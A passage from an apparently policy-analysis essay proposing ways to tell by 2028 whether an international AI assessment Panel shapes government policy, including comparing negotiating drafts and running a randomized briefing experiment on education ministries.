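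### What would show influence by 2028

Governments' submissions before the Geneva meeting record what they wanted before the Panel had published anything. If the "common understandings" of 2027 include a commitment that few governments had asked for but that closely follows one of the Panel's findings, that would be fairly strong evidence of influence. Outsiders would need the co-chairs to publish the negotiating drafts to see when the commitment appeared.

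Researchers should also look at subjects with no dramatic incident or company campaign behind them, such as the Panel's findings on neglected languages and on chatbots in schools. If a health ministry began to require tests in local languages before buying AI software, and its officials cited the Panel, neither the Hugging Face break-in nor Sam Altman could explain the requirement. A few such cases would be better evidence of the Panel's influence than another summit declaration about loss of control.

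An experiment could measure the effect directly. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. This made their towns about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The Panel could likewise randomly choose which education ministries receive a detailed briefing first. Even if all 193 UN members took part, the experiment would reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 10% to 25% in the share of ministries that changed their rules. Researchers could detect smaller effects by studying city governments or school districts, because there are many more of them.

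If by the end of 2028 governments have only cited the assessments, and new AI rules have all followed incidents or company warnings, it would be reasonable to conclude that the assessments had little effect of their own on policy. Researchers can test that conclusion only if governments keep and publish earlier drafts of the rules.
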